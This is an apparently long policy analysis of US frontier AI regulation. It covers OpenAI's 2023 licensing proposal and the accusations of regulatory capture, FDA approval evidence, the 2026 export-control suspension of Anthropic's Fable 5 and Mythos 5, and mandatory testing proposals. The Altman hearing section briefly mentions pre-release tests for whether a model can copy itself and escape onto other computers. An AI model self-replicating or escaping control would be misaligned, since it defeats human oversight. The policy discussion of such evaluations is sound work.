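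Some politicians want a limited version. Senator Tom Cotton urged the Commerce Department in July 2026 to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, Semafor reported. He argued that the models might contain hidden backdoors that audits could miss. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees, also citing security, compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and warn that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. These may be good reasons for a restriction, but it would still shield the labs.

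The size of the benefit is uncertain. A ban for contractors would not cover most private companies, and no American ban would affect customers in other countries. Airbnb has said that its AI work already runs overwhelmingly on American models, so there may be less business to win back than the 80,000 daily exchanges suggest. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, and a company that made the switch might choose Ergo over a closed model. The two committee chairmen want a national effort to build more American models like Ergo, which would replace the closed labs' Chinese competitors with American ones. China could also help the labs without any American law by limiting foreign access to its best models, which Outlook India reports Beijing is considering.

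The moat argument is strongest for domestic rivals. A rule on developers could slow a well-funded newcomer, such as xAI in 2023, and could stop an American company from releasing open weights. It wouldn't protect the frontier labs from each other, and it could leave them worse off against Chinese open-weight models than if there were no rule. A lab would need both a burdensome rule for American developers and a ban on American customers using foreign models to get the moat that critics describe. A lab that lobbied for both would deserve much more suspicion than one that lobbied only for the rule on developers.

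## Was OpenAI's 2023 call for a licensing agency an attempt to shut out rivals?

Critics accused OpenAI of using regulation to shut out rivals because Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency on May 16, 2023. He was testifying before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, less than six months after ChatGPT came out and two months after GPT-4. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who often criticizes the AI industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

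### What Altman proposed

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a record of the hearing, Altman's answer had three parts:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away.
- Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
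- Outside experts would audit whether a model met the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman agreed. In his milder written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for powerful models. Registration, unlike a license, would not make a developer wait for permission. He also wanted a broad range of experts and organizations, presumably including OpenAI, to help write the standards.

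Altman was vague about which models would need a license. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he was thinking of models closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, rather than current ones. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for a legal definition, Altman said that the easiest threshold would be the computing power used in training, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said he did not want to stop start-ups, individual researchers or open-source developers working below the threshold, though they might need some lighter rules.

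Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency. Altman answered that it might slow American companies while China moved ahead, and that it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Marcus then raised regulatory capture, meaning rules that do little except keep out small companies.

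Altman described the problem himself before anyone at the hearing accused him of causing it. This doesn't reveal his motive, because an honest witness and a well-prepared lobbyist would both do the same.

### The case that it was capture

Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro, a research intern at the Cato Institute, accused OpenAI of trying to shut out rivals in an article on Econlib, a free-market economics site. They point out that OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, took on a capped-profit structure in 2019 and had to promise investors a return. In their view, it could earn that return by constantly improving ChatGPT, which is expensive, or by getting the government to reduce the number of competitors. They see all the licenses, safety rules and tests Altman proposed as barriers to entry. Training costs already made the market difficult to enter, they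 argue, and regulatory capture would make it virtually impossible.

Crombie and Nicastro's further complaint, that Altman's warnings were too vague to be genuine, is weak because he named self-copying models and biological agents at the hearing. His written testimony supports their side better. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and had brought in the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to check whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. Altman was therefore asking Congress to require roughly what OpenAI already did. Pymetrics was in the same position when it lobbied for hiring audits.

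OpenAI also had unusual access to lawmakers. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* that Altman dined with dozens of them the evening before the hearing, and that several told CNBC they were impressed. Few start-ups could have arranged such a dinner. If Congress had created the agency, OpenAI would have been well placed to influence its first rules.

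In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argued that licensing is inherently anti-competitive and enriches incumbents. He made no claim about Altman's motives. He drew on his experience running a program with more than three million radio licenses. Broadcasters originally received their licenses in return for public duties, such as promoting a diversity of voices. Over the years the industry got those duties weakened or removed, while the license holders kept their protection from competitors.

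He still called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea". He wanted the safety standards and the new regulator, but for everyone who offers AI. His example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited that signal but didn't tell the manufacturer how to design the toy.

Wheeler's comparison with radio probably overstates how much an AI license would exclude. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, so licensing one means refusing the other. An AI agency could license every developer that passed its tests, though the cost and delay of getting a license might still keep companies out. Wheeler also objects that licensing only the most powerful models would leave out the open-source ones that anybody can modify. This is a reasonable worry about safety, but it weakens the case that licensing would shut out rivals, because the developers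 of those open-source models wouldn't need a license.

### The case that it was not

Altman asked for small companies to be exempt, which is the simplest argument against the accusation that he wanted to shut them out.

The exemption would have done OpenAI little harm, however, since most start-ups were no threat to it and many were its customers. Altman told Senator Cory Booker about the many new businesses building products on OpenAI's models. The competitors that could take business from OpenAI were Google, Anthropic and, soon, xAI, and all of them would have needed licenses once their models crossed the threshold. Altman expected only a few companies to reach the frontier anyway, because of the resources required, and he saw some benefit in that, since the government would have fewer to watch. The exemption is good evidence that he wasn't trying to shut out start-ups, but little evidence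 either way on whether he wanted to slow down the next frontier lab.

A second reply is that OpenAI, as the leader, would have been the first company to need a license, but that depends on the licensing threshold.

If Congress had set the licensing threshold above GPT-4, as Altman's answer to Hirono implies, competitors could have caught up with GPT-4 without a license, while OpenAI would have needed one to move further ahead. That would have been a very poor way to shut out rivals. But with a threshold at or below GPT-4's level, competitors would have needed permission to build what OpenAI was already selling. A threshold based on Altman's example of a model that can influence people's beliefs might have had this effect, because Marcus told the same hearing about research in which existing language models changed users' views. OpenAI could also have waited for its next license with little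 disruption, since Altman said it wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months.

It would be unfair to treat the persuasion example as OpenAI's plan, because Altman had asked to answer in writing and gave the example only when Ossoff told him to speculate. But he left the licensing threshold undecided, and that threshold determines whether the proposal mainly binds OpenAI or mainly protects it.

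Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough to pay for health insurance, so he didn't stand to profit as a shareholder. Marcus, who sat beside him, said Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent. Marcus had just told the senators that OpenAI had drifted from its mission, so he had no reason to flatter Altman. Altman could have had a commercial motive even if his fears were sincere.

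### How OpenAI behaved afterwards

Since the hearing doesn't settle the question, it makes sense to look at what OpenAI did later. The two readings predict different things, at least in their simple forms:

| Situation | If OpenAI wanted to shut out rivals | If OpenAI wanted binding safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| A strict rule would cover OpenAI but spare small developers | It resists | It accepts |
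| More rivals reach the frontier | It pushes harder for licensing | No change |
| Models become more capable | No change | It pushes harder for licensing |

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU AI Act. In 2022 the company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk, a label that would have required transparency and human oversight. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the law, and he withdrew the threat within days. The lobbying and the threat look bad for a company that had just asked to be regulated, but someone who wanted strict rules only for much more powerful systems could have both called for licensing and opposed the EU rules. The reported lobbying concerned a model weaker than GPT-4 and happened before the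 hearing, where Altman said that even current models didn't need licenses.

**California's SB 1047, 2024.** OpenAI's opposition to this bill is harder to excuse. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it exempted small developers, as Altman had wanted. It would have required large developers to write and follow a safety plan, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors. Those requirements matched much of his 2023 plan, apart from the license. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter in August 2024, arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

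OpenAI's preference for federal rules was at least consistent with Altman's earlier appeal to Congress. But Congress was nowhere near passing a comparable law, so in practice OpenAI was choosing between California's rules and none. Its opposition to SB 1047 is easier to explain if the accusers are right, because the bill would have constrained OpenAI without burdening start-ups.

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). He asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that Altman had openly embraced regulation two years earlier and now repeatedly rejected specific proposals.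 The other three witnesses said the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards, while Altman said this could be helpful but wasn't needed.

Cruz's question was leading, and someone can favor a light license while opposing a heavy-handed one. But Altman didn't make that distinction or mention that he had once proposed prior approval himself. When Senator Brian Schatz asked if self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He added that, having learned more about how the world works, he was more afraid of policy going too far.

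OpenAI later stopped calling for licensing, which is hard to explain on either reading. By then many more labs had passed the original GPT-4, so a company that wanted to shut out rivals had more reason to want licensing. Concern about safety should also have strengthened the case for it, because the models had improved a great deal.

Both readings can be adjusted to explain the reversal, so it doesn't help us choose between them. An accuser could say that a license was valuable to OpenAI only while it was well ahead, and was useless against rivals who had already arrived or who were in China. A defender could say that Altman had become more worried about losing to China, a danger he had already raised in 2023.

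Altman's promise at the same hearing to release an open model that summer is a little more informative. He said he wanted people to build on American technology, which is a competitive motive, but it would be odd for a company that wants to stop others from having a model to give one away.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules included a government evaluator without the power to block a release, and did not revive the company's 2023 call for licensing. That December, OpenAI's leaders joined the new calls for strict limits.

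### The change in politics

The politics of AI regulation in Washington changed between the two hearings, which could explain much of the reversal even if OpenAI never meant to shut out rivals. In 2023 senators from both parties were interested in a new agency, and Graham was more enthusiastic about licenses than Altman was. By May 2025 Donald Trump was president and wanted to remove barriers to AI, and Cruz was attacking European rules. Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval.

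Microsoft changed its position too. Wheeler notes that its president, Brad Smith, echoed Altman's call for licensing in 2023. In 2025, on a panel with Altman, Smith warned that preapproval requirements would slow innovation. That both companies shifted makes a cause outside either of them more likely, although Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so its shift isn't independent evidence.

OpenAI had also changed. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, reported that half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly 20% of the company now worked in sales. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, published on the blog thezvi, included the guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the changed mood.

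### What can be said about motive

That guess suggests a third reading, in which OpenAI supported strict regulation when it was popular and far off, and resisted it when it was specific or out of favor. In May 2023 the senators had no licensing bill before them, so Altman could support the idea without committing OpenAI to anything. The third reading fits Europe, California and the 2025 hearing better than either simple reading, but that is only modest support, since it is easy to fit a story to past events. It also describes the company's behavior without settling what Altman believed.

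Little evidence supports the claim that OpenAI designed the proposal to shut out start-ups and open-source developers. Altman asked for them to be exempt, and within two years he had come to oppose prior approval altogether. If OpenAI had seen a licensing agency as a way to keep out rivals, it would probably have pushed for one longer, at least in public. The narrower suspicion that OpenAI would have welcomed a license that slowed the next frontier lab is plausible but unproven.

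OpenAI also seems unlikely to have been ready to accept strict rules soon. It tried to weaken the European law and opposed the California one, both of which were much closer to taking effect than anything Altman discussed in the Senate. He may well have feared future models in 2023 and still been unwilling to let a regulator delay OpenAI's models.

Public statements probably can't reveal much more about whether OpenAI meant to shut out rivals. Internal documents from spring 2023 might, particularly any that show where OpenAI wanted the licensing threshold and which competitors it expected to exceed it.

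## How much does licensing bind a leading lab, and whom does it keep out?

OpenAI's 2023 proposal left most of the licensing process undefined, so it doesn't show how much a license would have bound the company. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a complete process, modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A lab would need approval from a hypothetical Federal AI Administration at several points between designing a model and selling it.

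*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a government might want to step in early. Dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly to people who evade the safeguards. A fine after release can't reverse these failures. Anderljung and colleagues still treat licensing as only one option, alongside an authority that would penalize labs for breaking safety standards. They warn that a regulator could stifle innovation with too many rules or move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

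### How approval would work

In the process described in *Certified Safe*, a developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use for training, and only models above 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) continue to the next step. No model had reached that level in 2024. The agency could also require a smaller model to continue if its design was unusual.

The developer then applies for permission to train. Its application describes the model's design, training data, timetable and safety measures, and the security of the data centers. It also predicts how well the model will perform at set points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application and would probably refuse permission if it found the predictions unreasonable.

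During training, inspectors compare the model's performance with the predictions. If a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, and the developer expects it to improve much more, the board can halt the run. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on a list of safety requirements and on experiments to show that the model meets each one. Training usually lasts several months, so doing this work during training reduces the delay afterwards.

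Once training ends, the developer runs the experiments. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it for a narrower use. For example, a model that only the lab's own employees will use may not need to pass every test that a public chatbot would.

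A developer that gets a license may legally deploy the model only where and how the license allows. The developer must also keep testing the model as new techniques appear, report incidents and admit inspectors.

The agency can therefore stop the lab at four points, and the later it does so, the more the lab stands to lose:

| When the agency acts | What it can do | What the lab has already spent |
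|---|---|---|
| Before training | Refuse permission to train | Research and planning |
| During training | Pause the run | Part of the training budget |
| After training | Refuse release, or limit it to certain uses | The whole training budget |
| After release | Fine the lab, or suspend or revoke its permission | The training budget and the cost of winning customers |

Licensing could in principle bind a lab more tightly than almost any other rule, but its effect depends largely on whether the agency knows what to require. The FAA has thousands of specific requirements for large airplanes, based on decades of experience, including that a flight attendant must have some way into the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier AI, and *Certified Safe* treats this as perhaps the most serious obstacle to licensing. Some of the dangers are unknown, and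 most tests become too easy for models within a few years. An agency without clear requirements might approve nearly every application, or keep labs waiting while it decided what to require.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a lab finishes a model on January 1 and its closest rival finishes an equally good one on July 1. Without licensing, the lab has the best model on the market for six months. If a licensing agency takes three months to review the lab's model and the rival needs no approval, the lab releases on April 1 and loses half its lead.

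These dates are invented, and the result depends on how long the rival has to wait:

| Illustrative case | Lab releases | Rival releases | Lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs a license | January 1 | July 1 | 6 months |
| Lab waits 3 months, rival is exempt or abroad | April 1 | July 1 | 3 months |
| Lab waits 3 months, rival just over 2 | April 1 | Early September | About 5 months |
| Both wait 3 months | April 1 | October 1 | 6 months |
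| Lab waits 3 months, rival waits 6 | April 1 | January 1 | 9 months |

Licensing changes the leading lab's lead over a rival by the difference between how long each waits for a license. If both wait three months, the lab loses three months of sales from its new model, but the delay doesn't help its rival catch up. If a newcomer has to wait longer than the lab, the lab's lead grows.

A review can also help a leading lab. If the lab sells the best approved model when a rival finishes a better one, a three-month review of the rival's model gives the lab three more months at the top. The leading labs overtake one another fairly often, so each would sometimes lose from a review and sometimes gain, while a newcomer with nothing on sale would only lose.

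The newcomer would also have no revenue from older models to cover its costs during the wait. If it spends $100 million a month on staff and computing (another invented figure), a three-month review would use up $300 million of its investors' money.

### Pioneers wait longer for medical devices

Frontier AI licensing has no long record, so the best evidence comes from other products that need approval before sale. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, Stern (2014) examined how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve high-risk medical devices between 1977 and 2007, comparing the first company to enter each new device category with the next one.

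The pioneers spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process. The extra wait equaled 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Stern estimates very roughly that such a delay could cost a company 8% of the device's lifetime earnings. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, the 2017 article based on this work, reports the same gap in approval times.

The FDA's need to understand a new technology doesn't seem to be the main reason pioneers waited longer. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer designs into categories of their own, such as devices with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first device in each of these categories still had a longer wait, although the FDA already knew how defibrillators worked.

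Uncertainty about what an application should contain appears to have mattered more. Approvals became faster for later entrants once the FDA published objective guidelines.

An AI agency would probably have the same problem. The lab with the most capable model would often be the first to seek approval for a new ability, and would have to work out with the agency how to test it. The next lab could copy the successful application. So Stern's result suggests that approval can burden the leader, though the burden is modest. If the leader's three-month review is 34% longer than the follower's, as in the table's third case, the leader loses less than a month of its lead.

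The pattern may not last either. Stern cites an earlier study of drugs in which the second company to enter a market spent about a week longer in approval than the first. Drug approval is well established, whereas devices vary more and their rules are less certain. AI licensing would presumably start out more like device approval, but the leader's disadvantage might fade if the agency gained experience and published clear tests.

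*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* finds that small companies are less likely to be pioneers in new device markets, which is consistent with the extra wait for pioneers being harder on companies with little money. So the same delay that burdens a leading lab may also discourage a small company from trying to overtake that lab.

### Easier approval brings in small companies

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain types of device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk:

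- Class III devices generally need full approval backed by clinical evidence, which costs a company $75 million on average.
- Class II devices typically need only a finding that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. This costs $24 million on average and delays sales by ten months.
- Class I devices generally require only that the manufacturer register its facility.

The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, so they are rough.

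Between 1980 and 2015 the FDA moved some types of device to a lower class while leaving similar types where they were. Rogers compared the two groups before and after each change, and found no evidence that they had been following different trends beforehand. That makes it more likely that the change in rules caused the differences that followed:

| Outcome | Class III to Class II (e.g., soft contact lenses) | Class II to Class I (e.g., ventilator tubing) |
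|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315% | Patent filings rose modestly |
| Entry by companies new to medical devices | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Entry by established device companies | Up fivefold | No change |
| Serious adverse events | No significant change | Fell significantly |

Innovation increased most at smaller companies with less experience of regulation. After devices moved to Class I, the prices of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32%, which Rogers attributes to stronger competition.

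These results suggest that approval requirements deter small entrants more than established companies. A small company must raise the money for an application before it has sold anything, and must learn a process its larger competitors already know. Rogers finds that this knowledge tends to stay inside the companies that have it.

The AI scheme in *Certified Safe* would openly reward experience. The board would base its supervision of a project partly on the applicant's maturity and familiarity with the process, and might let more trusted developers run some of the tests themselves. This is a sensible way for a small agency to use its staff, but it would also give established labs a faster route to market. In the table's last case, the newcomer waits six months and the established lab waits three.

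The 600% increase probably overstates licensing's effect on entry at the AI frontier. A Class III approval costs $75 million, which can be a large part of a device company's budget but would add only 7.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. If licensing applied only above a high compute threshold, most small AI companies would never need to apply. A lower threshold would make the comparison with medical devices much closer. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that its process could be prohibitively burdensome for small or new firms and that they may need subsidies.

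### Lawsuits as a substitute for approval

Surprisingly, adverse events fell when the FDA stopped reviewing devices before sale. Rogers thinks lawsuits were part of the reason. With FDA clearance, makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by pointing out that they had complied with the rules. When a device moved to Class I, its makers lost that defense and had more reason to prevent injuries.

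Two further findings support this explanation. Safety improved mostly at larger companies, which can't easily escape a big damages award by going bankrupt. A later round of deregulation, after manufacturers had already lost the defense, had no detectable effect on safety. Rogers concludes that liability can partly replace approval, especially for generic or low-risk products.

This evidence only weakly supports replacing AI licenses with lawsuits. Rogers studied established devices whose failures were mostly well understood, and warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a product fails can raise the risk. Frontier models are much closer to that early stage. The findings on entry are easier to apply to AI, because they depend on cost, delay and experience rather than on how well the product is understood.

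### Who would influence the agency

A licensing agency would have great power over a few companies, which would give them a strong incentive to influence it. The FDA gets slightly more than half of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety from manufacturers' fees. *Certified Safe* suggests similar fees for AI but notes the risk of regulatory capture. That risk could be greater than at the FDA, because an agency funded by only a few labs would depend heavily on each of them.

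The agency might need the labs' expertise too, since only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. Lab employees have already helped make the case for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Their involvement shows how closely the people who understand the technology are tied to the companies an agency would regulate, though it doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong.

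Industry ties may make an agency more willing to approve some new products, although critics of licensing usually expect a captured agency to keep rivals out. The FDA consults committees of outside experts about new products, and some of these experts have financial ties to industry. Another chapter of Stern's thesis analyzes their votes at 110 meetings over seven years. Members with a conflict of interest were 18% more likely to vote for a new medical device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug.

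The difference came from votes for competitors' products. Stern suggests that these members may have been trying to make approval easier for later devices. If advisers to an AI agency behaved similarly, capture would make licenses easier for everyone to get, so licensing would constrain the leading labs less without protecting them from rivals. Most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 also expected capture to lead to weak regulation.

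### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government made a frontier model's availability depend on official approval, without any licensing law. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Mythos 5 has powerful cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 is a public version with safeguards that limit access to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees, so Anthropic had to turn both models off for everyone.

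According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every lab, it would essentially halt new releases.

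Two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the limits on Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

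The export-control order used existing powers to produce much the same result as a licensing scheme for one company, which could not serve its customers until officials were satisfied. Legally, it was not a general licensing scheme, because it never forbade Americans to use the models, and an executive order the same month ruled out mandatory licensing for AI. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the export-control order an escalation in the use of export controls.

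Customers lost Fable 5 for about 19 days, about a fifth of the 93-day lead that Fable 5.1 later had over the best open-weight model. Anthropic's rivals kept selling their models throughout. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, noted that investors might doubt whether the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling it out.

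### Approval for a lab out of favor

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. It had sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and had refused the Pentagon's demand to let the military use them for any lawful purpose. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

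Kahn reported that some observers therefore saw the June order as punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or came from an extreme concern for national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the order was a punishment. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the government treated two similar models differently, but officials may have known or feared something they didn't disclose.

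When approval is discretionary and officials don't have to publish their criteria or give detailed reasons, a lab can't easily tell whether a decision was based on safety or politics, or prove its case in court. A lab in favor with the government might get quick approvals while its rivals wait, and an election could reverse their positions. Licensing is therefore a risky way to keep out competitors, because a lab that lobbied for it could later be the only one whose approvals are delayed.

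A law could reduce that risk by requiring published tests, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic said during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. But regulators lack clear tests. Even the detailed scheme in *Certified Safe* leaves pauses in training to the board's discretion, and the paper suggests that early requirements may have to be broad principles. Some discretion is unavoidable until people understand the dangers better, and a hostile official could use it to keep asking for more experiments.

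Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would give approval a basis in statute, but would require it only before release. By then the lab would have paid for training, so a refusal would be expensive. While it waited, the lab might still be able to use the model internally, for example to help build the next one, unless the law also restricted internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would by requiring tests before internal deployment. Internal use would be worth more to a leading lab with a large research program than to a newcomer that needed customers.

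Licensing binds a leading lab strongly, because a regulator could stop its model even after the lab had paid to train it. Vague standards or a captured agency would weaken that power.

Licensing would give a leading lab moderate protection from competitors. Domestic newcomers would have to wait for a license without revenue or experience of the process, but other frontier labs would face similar delays and foreign developers might face none.

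## How much does mandatory testing bind a lab, and does it raise the cost of entry?

Politicians use the word "testing" for anything from a private audit of a lab's paperwork to a government veto. Six choices determine how much force a testing rule has:

| Choice | Binds a lab less | Binds a lab more |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the test | The lab's paperwork | The model, including versions that only employees use |
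| Tester | The lab, or a firm it picks | An outsider the lab can't choose |
| Payer | The lab, which can take its business elsewhere | The government |
| Source of the standard | The lab | A public body |
| Result of a failure | The lab publishes the findings | The lab can't release the model |
| Result of a late test | The lab may release anyway | The lab must wait |

A public body could run excellent tests, and the rule would still do little if a lab could release its model whatever the result.

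### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. Khan (2026) reproduced the text and examined each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

The blueprint centers on CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department. Congress would first give CAISI permanent status, money, staff and secure computers. After that, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, then recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would decide for itself whether to release the model.

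CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could "deploy without penalty". Khan concludes that "mandatory" here is closer to "advisory". In practice, CAISI would be a well-funded government red team (a group that probes a system for weaknesses) with a disclosure duty.

Labs can release a model untested if CAISI misses the deadline, so the rule is weakest when CAISI has the most models to evaluate. As a hypothetical example, suppose CAISI can finish one evaluation a month, the deadline is 60 days, and four labs submit models on the same day. CAISI would evaluate two of the models, and the other two would go on sale untested. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late.

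OpenAI justifies this design by saying that good evaluation needs "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". That is a fair argument for letting outside researchers test models too, since one agency will miss things. It doesn't explain why nobody should be able to stop a release, because several testers could report to one official who decides. Khan is more sympathetic and calls keeping a government censor from coming between a company and its product a legitimate value. But Khan also thinks the design is weakest for the worst dangers, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

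The government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5, ten days after the blueprint appeared, supports both sides of this argument. It showed that a single official decision could take one company's model off the market. It also showed that the government could already act on a bad result, so a lab that ignored a CAISI warning would be taking a larger risk than the blueprint implies.

The blueprint's effect on OpenAI depends on what the company was already doing. According to the blueprint, frontier developers were already working with CAISI on pre-release evaluations. An executive order from the same week set up government vetting for up to a month before a model's release, and Newsday (2026) reported that participation was voluntary. For a lab that already cooperates, a mandate would mainly require it to publish the findings and prevent it from dropping out, an option that is most useful when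 a rival is about to release something better.

### Government testers or private ones

Under the blueprint, large developers would also hire an outside auditor every year, and CAISI-certified private firms would periodically assess the most advanced developers, including the models they use only internally.

Khan doubts that private firms are the right choice to test frontier AI. The usual reason to certify them is that the government has too much to check itself. That is why the federal government has private assessors check the security of cloud services, but there are only about five frontier labs. Hardly anyone outside the labs is qualified to audit frontier AI yet, so a private industry would have to start from nothing. Government testers might be ready sooner, could use classified intelligence about weapons, and wouldn't be paid by the company they were testing.

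The government lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the people who know how to use them, most of whom work at the labs. CAISI would have to hire some of these people, and many would probably return to industry later, so Khan wants cooling-off periods and rules that keep officials away from cases involving their former employers. The number of tests could also grow quickly, since each lab releases several models and uses others internally. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private testers would be reasonable.

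The case for government testers is fairly strong while there are so few labs, but it depends on officials not using tests to reward or punish companies.

Private auditors are hired and paid by the lab, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Khan mentions two standard remedies: making labs change auditors regularly and having someone else choose the auditor. Neither would stop a lab with an undemanding safety framework from easily passing the blueprint's yearly audit, which mainly checks whether a lab follows its own framework.

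### The FRONTIER Act in July 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to deal with that weakness. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. It would require two checks:

- A "large" developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. A developer is large if, over three years, it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
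- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. This is a private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, that judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would cover internal use of models as well as public releases.

The definition of "good enough" is loose. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The standard also favors popular products, because a lab with more customers can claim larger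 benefits, although more customers may also bring more misuse.

To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and propose its own benchmarks and methods for the department to approve. It would lose the license if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had spotted the problem and the lab had ignored its advice. Fathom, an organization that promotes such systems, prefers this approach to writing one testing method into law, because competing verifiers can keep improving their methods.

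Competition could also push standards down, because the lab would choose its verifier and would be tempted to pick the most lenient one. A lenient verifier would risk losing its license, but only once a failure came to light, and one that overlooked a rare danger might stay in business for years. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, except those involving willful misconduct. Few firms might take the job without that protection, but it removes one reason to be careful.

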